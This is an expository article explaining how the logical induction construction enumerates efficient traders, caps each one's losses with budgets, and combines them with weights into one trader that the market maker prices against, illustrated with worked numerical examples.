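# How logical induction combines infinitely many traders through budgets and weights

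## What a combined trader has to achieve

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) introduced it. The probabilities serve as prices in a market, and the method requires that no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount. There are infinitely many such programs, so the construction caps each one's losses, gives each a fixed weight and adds them all into a single combined trader. It then chooses prices that this trader cannot beat.

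### Uncertainty that no observation can settle

Probability theory developed around uncertainty about the world. Finding out how a hidden coin has landed requires looking at it, and Bayes' theorem then gives the rule for revising one's beliefs. Someone who knows what program a computer is running, and that it will print the 87,653rd digit of π, needs no further observations to work out the digit. But until somebody does the calculation, the sensible probability that the digit is a 7 is about 10 per cent.

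The laws of probability rule out that 10 per cent. Under one of them, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a theorem of arithmetic, and a theorem follows from anything, including "1+1=2". So a reasoner who obeys the law has to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. Later writers proposed applying the law only after someone has proved the implication, but that does not settle what the probability should be before then.

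People still need such probabilities. The standard example used to be the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, which mathematicians believed for generations on evidence that fell short of proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, recounts that Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, found with the AI system Claude, and that software checks confirmed it by the next day. By then mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assumed the hypothesis, in effect betting that it was true. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a more modest example, in which a program must judge whether another program will cooperate with it before any proof about the other's behaviour is available.

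The classical defence of probability theory also starts with betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's beliefs should never make such a set look fair. This demand is far too strong for mathematics. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) repeats the philosopher Ellery Eells's observation that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner does not. To be safe, the reasoner would have to know every logical fact. Even for a finite list of sentences, checking that the probabilities are consistent with one another is NP-complete, as *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) notes from older results, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

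Logical induction weakens the demand by considering only bookmakers who can compute their bets efficiently and by forbidding only unlimited losses.

### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one per day, that give every sentence of some formal language a price between 0 and 1. A *share* in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Its price is also the probability the reasoner behind the market gives the sentence. If "1+1=2" has a price of 0.9 on day 12, the reasoner gives it a 90 per cent probability that day and must buy or sell shares in it at 90 cents. In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues build, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any one day, so the market can be pictured as a spreadsheet that gains a column every day.

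The market receives proved sentences from a *deductive process*, a slow, computable outside source that releases a growing finite set of them day by day and never takes one back. For instance, by day n it might have released every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The aim is to get ahead of this source by pricing sentences high long before their proofs appear. A market that only copied the source, pricing each sentence at 0 until its proof appears and at 1 from then on, would be easy to build but would not achieve this.

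Plausible worlds give shares a value before the proofs arrive. A *plausible world* is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that is consistent, by propositional logic (the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if"), with everything the deductive process has released so far. For example, suppose nobody has yet computed a program's output on the input 7. Propositional logic alone doesn't rule out that "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" are both true, so some worlds that make both true are plausible until the deductive process releases "it does not output both 0 and 1". No plausible world ever makes both a sentence and its negation true, because propositional logic rules that out from the start.

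This leniency has a practical reason. Given finitely many sentences and released theorems, a program can try every combination of truth values and check which ones are consistent with those theorems. It can't check consistency with all of arithmetic this way.

### Traders and their strategies

A *trader* is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day, a rule that sets how much of each sentence to buy or sell at any given market prices. An *efficient* trader computes its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, meaning at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Garrabrant and colleagues do not insist on this particular limit. A stricter one would give a market that runs faster but learns less.

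"Logical Induction" gives an example of a strategy that compares the price of a sentence φ with the price of "not not φ". The trader buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one. The number of shares it trades of each equals the price difference in dollars, so it makes no trade when the prices are equal. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the shares cancel and the trader keeps a cent.

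The amounts that the combined trader buys and sells must vary continuously with the prices. If a sentence means "my price today is below 50 cents", a trader that buys one share of it whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise wins at every possible price. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must have a price at which it does neither, and the market can settle there.

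Selling a share one does not own means taking the cash now and owing $1 if the sentence is true. With that convention any set of trades has a definite value in each world. Suppose a trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of its negation at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The net outlay is $2.47. Suppose also that the deductive process has so far released nothing about any of these sentences. Four cases are then plausible:

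| | Goldbach true | Goldbach false |
|---|---|---|
| "1+1=2" true | +$0.53 | +$1.53 |
| "1+1=2" false | −$6.47 | −$5.47 |

On the day the deductive process releases "1+1=2", the lower row disappears. The trader is then at least 53 cents ahead, although Goldbach's conjecture is still undecided.

### Exploitation and the criterion

A trader *exploits* a market if the values of its holdings, across all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, are bounded below but not above.

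The simplest case in *Logical Induction* is a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, while a trader buys one share every day. Suppose a proof appears on day 100. On day 99, there are still plausible worlds in which the sentence is false and the trader has lost $49.50, its largest loss at any point. From day 100, every share, including those already bought, is worth $1 in every plausible world. By day 1,000 the trader is up $500, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day.

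A trader can profit from sentences that are never proved. Let φ and ψ be sentences such that "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is provable alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 altogether. While both sentences can still be false together, the trader might lose the whole $5. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead, even though neither φ nor ψ will ever pay out. If the prices stay the same, the trader can exploit the market by repeating the purchase forever.

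To exploit the market, a trader must keep its losses within a fixed limit in every plausible world, but its gains need to keep growing only in some plausible worlds. Suppose the deductive process never refutes a certain sentence, whose price starts at 50 cents and halves every day. A trader that buys one share a day spends less than $1 in total, and after n days there is still a plausible world in which its shares are worth n dollars. This counts as exploitation, even though the trader may never realize the gains. If the price stayed at 50 cents, the same purchases would not count unless the sentence were proved, because the possible losses would also grow without limit. Since unrealized gains count, a market that can't be exploited cannot let the price of an unrefuted sentence sink to zero.

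A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits the market. Such a market is called a logical inductor. In Levine's paraphrase, no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit.

The criterion allows a trader to win a million dollars from a logical inductor, as long as its winnings stay below some finite limit. It also allows the prices to be nonsense for any finite number of days, so a market could price every sentence at $1 for its first thousand days and still qualify. In the long run, though, the price of every sentence has to settle down. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy one share at the bottom of each swing and sell it at the top, gaining 20 cents each time and never holding more than one share. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the method only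 to be computable and hard to exploit, but they use similar arguments to derive ten other properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner about mathematics, including consistent probabilities in the limit and good calibration.

### One trader in place of infinitely many

If a single trader's strategy is known in advance, there are always prices that leave it with nothing to gain. But those prices may let another trader make a large profit, and the criterion covers every efficient trader. There are infinitely many of these, so a market that meets the criterion can't be built by dealing with them one at a time.

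The construction first builds one trader that exploits a market whenever any efficient trader does, then sets prices that this combined trader cannot exploit. No efficient trader can exploit the resulting market, because the combined trader would then exploit it too. The combined trader does not have to be efficient itself. It only needs to be a trader whose trades a program can compute each day.

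The combined trader is a *weighted mixture*: it multiplies each trader's orders by a fixed positive number, the trader's weight, and adds up the results. Suppose three traders have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. If the first wants to buy four shares of a sentence, the second to sell four and the third to buy eight, the mixture buys 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 shares. In every world, the mixture's profit or loss is the same weighted sum of the traders' profits and losses. Now suppose the list of traders is infinite, with each weight half the one before, so that the weights sum to 1. If the third trader is $8,000 ahead in some plausible world and none of the others has lost more than $1, the mixture has an eighth of $8,000, minus at most 87.5 cents for the others' losses, so it is at least $999 ahead. If the third trader's gains grow without limit, so do the mixture's, because the weight only reduces those gains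 by a constant factor. This depends on the limit on the others' losses, since a trader with unlimited losses could cancel the gains of a better one.

Garrabrant and colleagues divide the work among three procedures. *Budgeter* takes a trader and a budget b, and uses past prices and the sentences proved so far to scale down the day's orders wherever they could take the trader's losses past b dollars in some plausible world. *TradingFirm* multiplies each of these budgeted versions by its weight and adds the results to form the combined trader's strategy for the day. *MarketMaker* uses that strategy and the earlier price lists to search for the day's prices.

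TradingFirm passes on a rule for responding to prices, so the procedure is not circular even though the trades depend on prices that do not exist yet. MarketMaker tests candidate price lists against the rule until it finds one at which the combined trader's purchases and sales on day n gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world, plausible or not. The limit is 50 cents on the first day, 25 on the second and 12.5 on the third, so the total gain always stays below $1. The argument needs only that the combined trader's wealth has some upper bound. The new prices are added to the history, which Budgeter starts from the next day.

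## Listing every efficient trader

The combined trader adds up a list of traders, so a program must be able to write out that list entry by entry. Listing all programs is easy because each program is a finite piece of text. One can go through every possible text from the shortest upwards, in alphabetical order within each length. Garrabrant and colleagues list Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers used as a standard model of a program. Each machine receives the day number n as its only input.

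Most of these programs make useless traders, which does little harm. But some never stop running. The market can't set the day's prices until it has a strategy from every trader taking part, so even one such program would permanently prevent it from setting prices.

### Why no filter works

We cannot list the efficient traders by going through all programs and striking out the inefficient ones, because no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it runs in polynomial time. Gajser (2013) showed this in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*. The proof uses the halting problem, Alan Turing's discovery that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

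The same argument applies to traders. Given any program H, we can build a trader that runs H for n steps on day n. If H is still running after those steps, the trader submits an empty order and finishes. If H has stopped, the trader goes into an endless loop. This trader is efficient if H never stops. If H stops at its millionth step, the trader works for 999,999 days and hangs on the next, so it isn't efficient. A filter that recognized efficient traders would therefore also determine whether H ever stops, which no program can do in general.

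Even for programs known to run in polynomial time, no algorithm can decide whether the running time stays within a constant multiple of a given power nᵏ. Emanuele Viola showed this in an answer to *Are runtime bounds in P decidable?* on Theoretical Computer Science Stack Exchange. If the trader above delayed for nᵏ⁺¹ steps instead of looping forever, it would always run in polynomial time, but whether it stayed within a constant multiple of nᵏ would still depend on whether H stops.

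### Pairing every program with every time limit

Garrabrant and colleagues impose time limits, so they don't have to determine how fast a program runs. They list all pairs (M, f), where M is a Turing machine and f is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, such as 3n² + 5. Each pair defines one trader. On day n, the trader runs M for at most f(n) steps. If M finishes in time and its output is a valid strategy for that day, the trader uses it. Otherwise, the trader makes no trade that day.

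The lists of machines and polynomials are both infinite, so working through every polynomial for the first machine would mean never reaching the second machine. The usual solution is to go along diagonals, taking the pairs in order of the sum of their positions in the two lists: (1, 1), then (1, 2) and (2, 1), then (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and so on. Every pair then comes up after finitely many others.

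Every entry on this list is efficient because it runs its machine for at most f(n) steps, and counting the steps and checking the output also take only polynomial time. The trader that hangs on its millionth day is now harmless because the limit stops it.

Every efficient trader is also on the list. Suppose a program M never needs more than 7n³ steps. The pair (M, 7n³) never runs out of time, so it makes exactly the trades that M would make. Nobody has to know that 7n³ is the right limit, because the list pairs M with every polynomial. Each efficient trader appears infinitely often, because larger limits such as 8n³ and 7n³ + 1 also work, and adding a pointless instruction to M gives a new machine with the same trades. This repetition is harmless because the argument needs only one copy. The list could also use only the limits n + 1, n² + 2, n³ + 3 and so on, because for any polynomial, one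 of these limits is at least as large on every day.

The list also contains versions of good traders that are cut short by a time limit. A program might decide quickly what to buy but need a long calculation to decide when to sell, so under a tight time limit it would only ever buy. This version may trade terribly, but it is still efficient, so a complete list has to include it.

The technique goes back to the early days of complexity theory, when Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, used it to list every sequence of binary digits that a machine can print within a given time limit. They modified each machine so that if it was ever late with a digit, it printed zeros from then on. They also proved that, although this class of sequences can be listed, no procedure can decide whether the sequence a given machine prints belongs to it. The rule for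 traders is milder, because a late trader loses only that day and may trade again on the next.

Since M sees only the day number, the whole list can exist before the market opens. Prices enter only through the strategies.

### Starting trader k on day k

The combined trader can't collect infinitely many strategies in a day. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore keep the trader at position k idle until day k, so only the first trader is active on day 1 and only the first hundred are active on day 100.

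A trader that can exploit the market may therefore miss its early opportunities. In the earlier example of a market that always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, suppose the trader that buys a share a day is at position 1,000. Had it started on day 1, it would be $5,000 ahead by day 10,000. Because it starts on day 1,000, it is $4,500.50 ahead, and the gap of $499.50 never widens.

The same holds for any trader. A share's price and its final value both lie between $0 and $1, so buying or selling one share changes a trader's worth by at most $1 in any world. If a trader would have bought or sold a total of 300 shares on the days it missed, its worth on every later day is within $300 of what it would have been. A trader that would never have been more than $20 down in any plausible world is therefore never more than $320 down. Gains that would have grown without limit still do, because they shrink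 by at most $300. So a trader that exploits the market from day 1 also exploits it from day k.

Some traders rely on trades they never made. For example, a program may be written to buy five shares in its first week and sell them in its second. If it is idle for the first week, it sells five shares it does not own and may owe $5 that it would not otherwise owe. This loss is fixed, and the calculation above already allows for it.

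Trader k could start on day 2ᵏ instead of day k. Only ten traders would then be active on day 1,024, but later traders would wait far longer. The proof requires only that every trader eventually starts and that finitely many are active on any day.

### A toy list

Imagine that the list of machines begins with three programs. Program A buys one share of "1+1=2" every day and takes 2n steps to produce its strategy on day n. Program B sells one share and takes 2ⁿ steps. Program C prints a rule that jumps from buying to selling at 50 cents, which is not a valid strategy because it is not continuous. Let the time limits begin with n + 1, n² + 1 and n³ + 1. Going along the diagonals gives these first six entries:

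| Position | Program | Limit | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | n + 1 | buys (needs 2 steps, has 2) | late (needs 4, has 3) | late (needs 6, has 4) |
| 2 | A | n² + 1 | idle | buys (needs 4, has 5) | buys (needs 6, has 10) |
| 3 | B | n + 1 | idle | idle | late (needs 8, has 4) |
| 4 | A | n³ + 1 | idle | idle | idle |
| 5 | B | n² + 1 | idle | idle | idle |
| 6 | C | n + 1 | idle | idle | idle |

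Entry 1 runs program A with too little time, so it trades once and exceeds its time limit on every later day. Entry 2 has enough time every day, so it makes all of A's trades from day 2 on. Entry 4 duplicates entry 2 from day 4 on.

Entry 5 never trades. Its program, B, would meet the limit of n² + 1 steps on days 1 to 4, but the entry is still idle then. On day 5, B needs 32 steps and has only 26, and the gap keeps growing. Because B takes exponential time, it can trade on only finitely many days under any polynomial limit. Program C never trades under any limit.

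### The order of the list and the language of strategies

The proof works for any order that a program can generate, because it requires only that each efficient trader appear somewhere in the list. The order still matters a good deal in practice, because it determines when a trader starts and, through the weights, how much its trades count. It also affects which sentences the market prices, since a sentence can have a price above zero only on days when the combined trader trades it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the running time of their algorithm is undefined until someone fixes the order. For experiments with a small version, it would make sense to put the most interesting traders first.

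A second choice is what a strategy may express. No program can list all continuous rules for responding to prices, so "Logical Induction" restricts strategies to formulas in a fixed notation. A formula can combine fractions and the prices of sentences on any day up to the current one, using addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and the reciprocal 1/max(1, x), whose denominator is never less than 1. Every such formula is continuous, so checking a machine's output only requires checking its syntax.

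The notation can express a good approximation to a sudden decision. If p is today's price in dollars, the formula min(1, max(0, 6 − 10p)) gives one share at 50 cents or less, half a share at 55 cents and none at 60 cents or more. (The smaller of two quantities is available because min(x, y) equals −max(−x, −y).)

A strategy may also name an intermediate result and reuse it, which is how traders keep track of their own past trades. For example, the trader that profits from a price swinging between 40 and 60 cents uses a formula that mentions the previous day's holdings twice, and the formula for those holdings mentions the day before's twice, and so on back to the first day. Without names, the formula would have about a billion terms by day 30, whereas with names it grows by a few lines a day.

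Garrabrant and colleagues call the details of this notation somewhat arbitrary. They need strategies to be continuous, short enough for an efficient program to write out, and expressive enough to catch many kinds of mispricing. They suggest several alternatives, such as allowing only formulas made of straight-line pieces, or hiding the prices and letting traders draw random truth values for a sentence, with "true" drawn with probability equal to the sentence's price.

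### Faster and slower traders

The pairing trick also works with other time limits. Pairing each machine with n, 2n, 3n and so on gives a list of linear-time traders, and the rest of the construction stays the same. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly because it makes traders easy to combine. A trader that runs n others for n³ steps each needs about n⁴ steps, which is still polynomial, and several of their proofs use such traders. But running n linear-time traders for n steps each takes n² steps, which is not linear.

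Exponential limits also work, but some limit is necessary. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that no single time limit covers every computable sequence. Given a list of all the sequences within the limit, a program can print the opposite of the first digit of the first sequence, then the opposite of the second digit of the second, and so on. The result is computable but differs from every sequence on the list. By the same argument, no program can list all computable traders using only programs that always finish.

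Even if such a list existed, every computable market could be exploited by at least one trader on it. A trader with enough time could compute today's prices in advance. It could then determine whether a sentence meaning "my price today is below 50 cents" is true, and buy one share if it is or sell one if it isn't. Either way it gains at least 50 cents, and it can limit its risk by waiting for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next. Requiring continuity does not prevent this, because the order is a fixed number that does not depend on the price.

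The market therefore needs more computing time than the traders it has to withstand. *Logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains a related theorem about programs that predict a stream of bits. One predictor dominates another if the probability it gives to the correct bits is always at least some fixed fraction of the other's. The theorem is that a predictor with a given time limit cannot, in general, dominate all predictors with the same limit.

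If exponential-time traders cannot exploit a market, polynomial-time traders cannot either, because every polynomial-time trader is also an exponential-time trader. Scott Garrabrant has proved that skipping days turns a logical inductor built against polynomial-time traders into one against exponential-time traders. The new inductor keeps only the prices from days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day kept is day 2^(2ⁿ). It is a logical inductor relative to what the deductive process has released by those same days.

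The proof assumes that an exponential-time trader exploits the thinned-out market and derives a contradiction. A second trader, in the original market, copies the first one's nth trade on day 2^(2ⁿ) and does nothing on other days. If the first trader needs 2^(n³) steps to produce its nth strategy, for example, its tenth takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. The second trader produces that strategy on day 2¹⁰²⁴, so the number of steps is smaller than the day number. This remains true for later strategies because 2ⁿ outgrows n³, as it does every other power of n. The second trader therefore runs in polynomial time. It makes the same trades at the same prices as the first, so it exploits the original market, which is impossible.

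Keeping days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would not be enough. The nth strategy would then fall on day 2^n (the tenth on day 1,024), and 2^(n³) grows faster than any polynomial in 2^n.

The converse of the theorem is false. Prices on the skipped days could be anything, so a market's prices may never converge even if exponential-time traders can't exploit its thinned-out version. Skipping days also saves no computation, since reaching the tenth day of the thinned-out market requires running the original for 2¹⁰²⁴ days.

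## Why each trader's losses must be capped

A complete list of efficient traders includes some that lose money without limit. If we only gave each trader a weight and added up their orders, these losses could cancel the gains of a trader that exploits the market.

### Mirror images

For every efficient trader, a second trader runs the same program but reverses each order, selling wherever the original buys. A third reverses the orders and multiplies them by 100. The second and third take barely longer to run than the original, so both are on the list. Whenever the original gains $1 in some world, the second loses $1 there and the third loses $100.

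Suppose the market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, and the deductive process has already released the sentence. Trader 3 buys two shares a day and earns $1 a day. Trader 6 sells 200 shares a day and loses $100 a day. If the weights start at 1/2 and halve at each position, trader 3 has weight 1/8 and trader 6 has weight 1/64. If we ignore all other traders, the mixture gains 12.5 cents a day from trader 3 and loses about $1.56 a day from trader 6. It therefore loses about $1.44 a day and fails to exploit the market, even though trader 3 does exploit it.

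Setting prices against this mixture makes things worse. At any price, the mixture sells 200/64 − 2/8 = 2.875 shares a day. The market maker needs a price at which this order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, even in a world where "1+1=2" is false. At 50 cents the order would gain $1.44 in such a world, so the price must be much lower, and by day 10 it can be no more than about 0.03 cents. Trader 3 then buys its two shares a day for almost nothing and earns nearly $2 a day forever. The market now prices a theorem as almost certainly false, only because the trader betting against it placed bigger orders.

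The losses can also cancel the gains exactly. If trader 5, with weight 1/32, sold four shares for every share that trader 3 bought, their orders would cancel in the mixture. If there were no other traders, the mixture would then place no orders and could not profit at any price.

Let w be one trader's weight, G its gain so far in some world, and L the total weighted loss of all the other traders in that world. The market maker keeps the mixture's gain, wG − L, below $1, so G is less than (1 + L)/w. If L can grow without limit, G can too. But if the other traders' weighted losses can never total more than $3, a trader with weight 1/8 always stays less than $32 ahead.

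### Profits that need ever larger stakes

Even a trader with a good strategy can run up unlimited losses. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that profits from every swing in a sentence's price but buys 10 shares on the first swing, then 100, then 1,000. Suppose it buys each batch at 40 cents and sells it at 60, and that the sentence remains undecided throughout:

| Shares in batch | Cost | Trader's worth before selling, if the sentence is false | Cash after selling |
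|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4 | −$4 | $2 |
| 100 | $40 | −$38 | $22 |
| 1,000 | $400 | −$378 | $222 |
| 10,000 | $4,000 | −$3,778 | $2,222 |

The trader finishes every batch ahead, but its worst plausible worth has no lower bound, so it does not exploit the market. Including it also weakens the mixture's protection against the other traders. At a weight of 1/64, its fourth batch alone can raise L to $59, which would allow a trader with weight 1/8 to gain as much as $480. Each further batch raises that limit about tenfold.

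The trader described earlier exploits the same price swings safely because it never holds more than one share. In Garrabrant and colleagues' proof, a trader with h shares buys at most 1 − h more when the price is low and sells at most h when the price is high. At the prices above, it is never down more than 40 cents.

Dropping the lower bound from the definition of exploitation would make the trader with the growing batches count too, but then no market could meet the criterion. If the deductive process never settles a sentence, one trader can buy a share of it every day while another sells one. At a price of p dollars, the buyer gains 1 − p if the sentence is true, and the seller gains p if it is false. These two amounts add up to $1 a day, so at least one trader's total must grow without limit, whatever the prices. Worlds where the sentence is true and worlds where it is false both stay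 plausible forever, so at least one of the traders would exploit the market. With the lower bound, neither trader exploits a market that keeps the price at 50 cents, because each could also lose without limit.

### Losses in worlds that turn out to be impossible

The definition counts losses in every plausible world, including worlds that later proofs rule out. The trader that bought "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day never bought a worthless share, yet just before the proof appeared it was down $49.50 in some plausible world. A $10 cap would interfere with this trader, but a $50 cap would not.

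A cap has to work on the day of the trade, and no program can tell in general which sentences are true. The cap therefore can't be based only on losses in the true world, where every sentence has its actual truth value. Waiting for a proof doesn't solve this, because some sentences are never proved or disproved.

Counting only true losses would also make the criterion impossible to meet. For every true sentence, some efficient trader buys one share of it a day. This trader never loses in the true world, so it would exploit any market in which the price did not approach $1. For every false sentence, a trader that sells one share a day would force the price towards $0. Prices would therefore have to approach $1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and $0 for every false one, including sentences that can't be proved or disproved. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, no computable method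 whose probabilities are consistent in the limit can achieve this even for all true statements of the form "for every x, ...".

The actual definition makes no such demand, because worlds in which an unprovable truth is false stay plausible and count against its buyer.

### Smaller weights, shorter lists and smaller trades

Reducing a trader's weight works if its losses are steady, but not if they keep doubling. If trader 6 had a weight of 1/1,000, its $100 daily loss would cost the mixture only 10 cents a day, less than the 12.5 cents that trader 3 brings in. But a trader can double its stakes every day and remain efficient, because writing 2ⁿ in binary takes only n + 1 digits. Suppose such a trader loses 2ⁿ dollars on day n and has a weight of one trillionth. On day 50 alone it costs the mixture more than $1,000, while trader 3 has contributed at most $6.25 in total. The same eventually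 happens with any positive weight, and a weight of zero would remove the trader from the mixture.

Removing the bad traders from the list would require a way to recognize them. But whether a trader exploits the market depends on all future days, so a finite record is never enough to tell. A trader that is down $1,000 may never fall further and may go on to win without limit, while one that is up $1,000 may start losing tomorrow.

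Inspecting a trader's program can't in general show whether it will exploit the market either, for the same reason that no filter can pick out the efficient traders. For example, a trader could run a program H for n steps on day n, then buy a share of "1+1=2" at 50 cents if H is still running and sell one if H has stopped. Once the deductive process has released the sentence, the trader gains without limit if H runs forever and loses without limit if H ever stops, so a test for exploitation would solve the halting problem.

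A cap on a trader's losses must limit each order before the trade takes place. Dropping a trader once it had lost $100 would be too late, because its first order could lose far more. For example, a trader might sell 4ⁿ shares of "1+1=2" at 50 cents on day n. The list contains infinitely many copies of this trader, and the copy at position k starts on day k with an order that loses 4ᵏ/2 dollars, or 2ᵏ⁻¹ dollars after weighting by 2⁻ᵏ. A copy at position 20 would cost the mixture more than $500,000 on its first order, and later copies would cost even more. The $100 rule would also exclude a trader that first fell $150 behind and then won without limit.

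Another option is to limit the size of trades, for example to one share per trader per day. Methods for combining expert forecasts often make a similar assumption, that each day's loss lies within a fixed range. Limiting trades prevents sudden large losses, but a trader that loses 50 cents every day still has no cap on its total losses. If a good trader's mirror image comes earlier in the list, it has a larger weight, so its trades still outweigh the good trader's.

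The ban would also prevent large trades that carry no risk. Suppose φ costs 2⁻ⁿ dollars less than "not not φ" on each day n. A trader that buys 2ⁿ shares of φ and sells 2ⁿ shares of "not not φ" makes $1 that day in every plausible world, because the two sentences always have the same truth value. It can repeat this every day and exploit the market without risking any money. If it could trade only one share of each sentence per day, its total profit would never reach $1.

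### What a cap must do

A cap therefore has to respond to a trader's possible losses, whatever the size of its orders. For a budget of b dollars, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their procedure Budgeter has two properties:

- On every day, the capped trader's worth is at least −b dollars in every world plausible on that day.
- If the original trader's worth has stayed above −b dollars in all plausible worlds on every day up to and including day n, the capped trader makes exactly the same trade on day n.

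The construction needs both properties. Cancelling every order would limit losses, but it would also eliminate the traders that the mixture needs. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so any budget b above that limit leaves all its trades unchanged, and it still exploits the market after capping. No program can work out a sufficient budget for every such trader, so the construction tries each trader with every whole-number budget, much as it pairs each program with every time limit.

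*Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher, 2017) describes Budgeter as limiting a trader's possible losses without affecting its possible wins, which is true only of traders that stay within their budget. With a budget of $100, the trader with the growing batches could not buy its third batch in full, because the purchase would leave it $378 down in some plausible world. It would then miss at least part of the $200 profit on that batch.

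The capped strategy must also remain a continuous rule for responding to prices, so that the market maker can still set prices against it.

Traders can have different budgets. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) adapts the construction to forecasting a sequence of observations, with "gamblers" in place of traders. Its general condition for combining gamblers is that their worst possible losses, each multiplied by the gambler's weight, must have a finite sum. For instance, if trader k can lose up to k dollars and has weight 2⁻ᵏ, the sum is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + ... = $2. But if trader k can lose up to 2ᵏ dollars, each trader adds $1 and the sum is infinite, even though every trader's losses are capped.

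In the example with traders 3 and 6, capping trader 6's losses at $100 limits the mixture's loss from that trader to at most $1.56 in total, instead of $1.56 every day. If the price stayed at 50 cents a share, trader 3's contribution of 12.5 cents a day would make up for this within 13 days, and the mixture's profit would then grow without limit, so the market maker can no longer keep the price there. Once trader 6 has lost its $100, only trader 3's order remains, so the mixture buys a quarter of a share every day and the price of "1+1=2" has to approach $1.

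## How the budgeting procedure caps a trader's losses

On day n, Budgeter receives a budget of b dollars, one trader's strategies for days 1 to n, the price lists up to day n − 1 and the sentences released so far. It returns a new strategy for day n. The trader that follows these new strategies is the *budgeted copy* of the original. Only budgeted copies enter the market, but Budgeter tracks what the original would have gained or lost.

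### The bankruptcy test and the multiplier

Budgeter first checks whether the original trader has already gone bankrupt. It computes the value of the original's holdings at the end of every earlier day, in every world that was plausible on that day. If any of these values is −b dollars or less, the copy makes no trade today.

If the original passes, Budgeter looks at today's order in each world that is plausible today. The *money left* in a world is b plus the value there of the original's holdings before today's trade. If the order would lose no more than the money left, that world allows the order in full. If it would lose more, that world allows only a fraction of it: the money left divided by the loss. Budgeter multiplies the whole order by the smallest fraction that any plausible world allows. In the definition that Garrabrant and colleagues give, this multiplier is the smallest value,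 over all plausible worlds, of

1 / max(1, loss ÷ money left)

If the order gains money in a world, its loss there is negative, so that world has a value of 1 and requires no cut. The money left is always positive, because every world plausible today was also plausible yesterday, and the original trader has just passed the bankruptcy test in those worlds. A loss of exactly b dollars counts as bankruptcy because the formula would otherwise divide by zero the next day.

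IssaRice's *Logical inductor construction* gives the example of someone with $10 left who will lose either $30 or $50 and doesn't know which. Cutting the order to a fifth of its size limits the loss to $6 or $10. The order must shrink until the loss in each possible world is no more than the money left in that world. If there were another possible world with a $12 loss and $2 left, the order would have to shrink to a sixth, even though $12 is the smallest of the three losses.

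### A worked case

Suppose a trader has a budget of $2 and has already bought three shares of ψ at 50 cents, for $1.50. Its strategy today is to buy two shares of φ at any price, and the price turns out to be 40 cents. The deductive process has released nothing about either sentence, so four cases are plausible:

| World | Money left | Full order | Fraction allowed | Original afterwards | Copy afterwards |
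|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ true, ψ true | $3.50 | +$1.20 | 1 | +$2.70 | +$2.25 |
| φ true, ψ false | $0.50 | +$1.20 | 1 | −$0.30 | −$0.75 |
| φ false, ψ true | $3.50 | −$0.80 | 1 | +$0.70 | +$1.00 |
| φ false, ψ false | $0.50 | −$0.80 | 0.625 | −$2.30 | −$2.00 |

Only the last world requires a cut, so the copy buys 0.625 × 2 = 1.25 shares, which cost the 50 cents it has left in that world.

The original's full order would have left it $2.30 down in that world, so the original fails the bankruptcy test from the next day on. Suppose the deductive process releases ψ on that next day. The last world is then no longer plausible, and the copy is at least $1 ahead in every world that remains. The copy still can't trade, because the test checks each past day against the worlds that were plausible on that day. Fletcher writes that Budgeter prevents an overspent trader from making any future trades.

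The worked case shows that the test does stop traders, which answers IssaRice's question about whether it is there only to keep the formula defined. It also shows that any cut is final, because Budgeter reduces an order only if the full order would take the original below −b dollars in some plausible world, and the original then fails the test on every later day. A copy therefore makes the same trades as the original, perhaps forever. If it stops matching the original, it makes at most one reduced trade and then does nothing.

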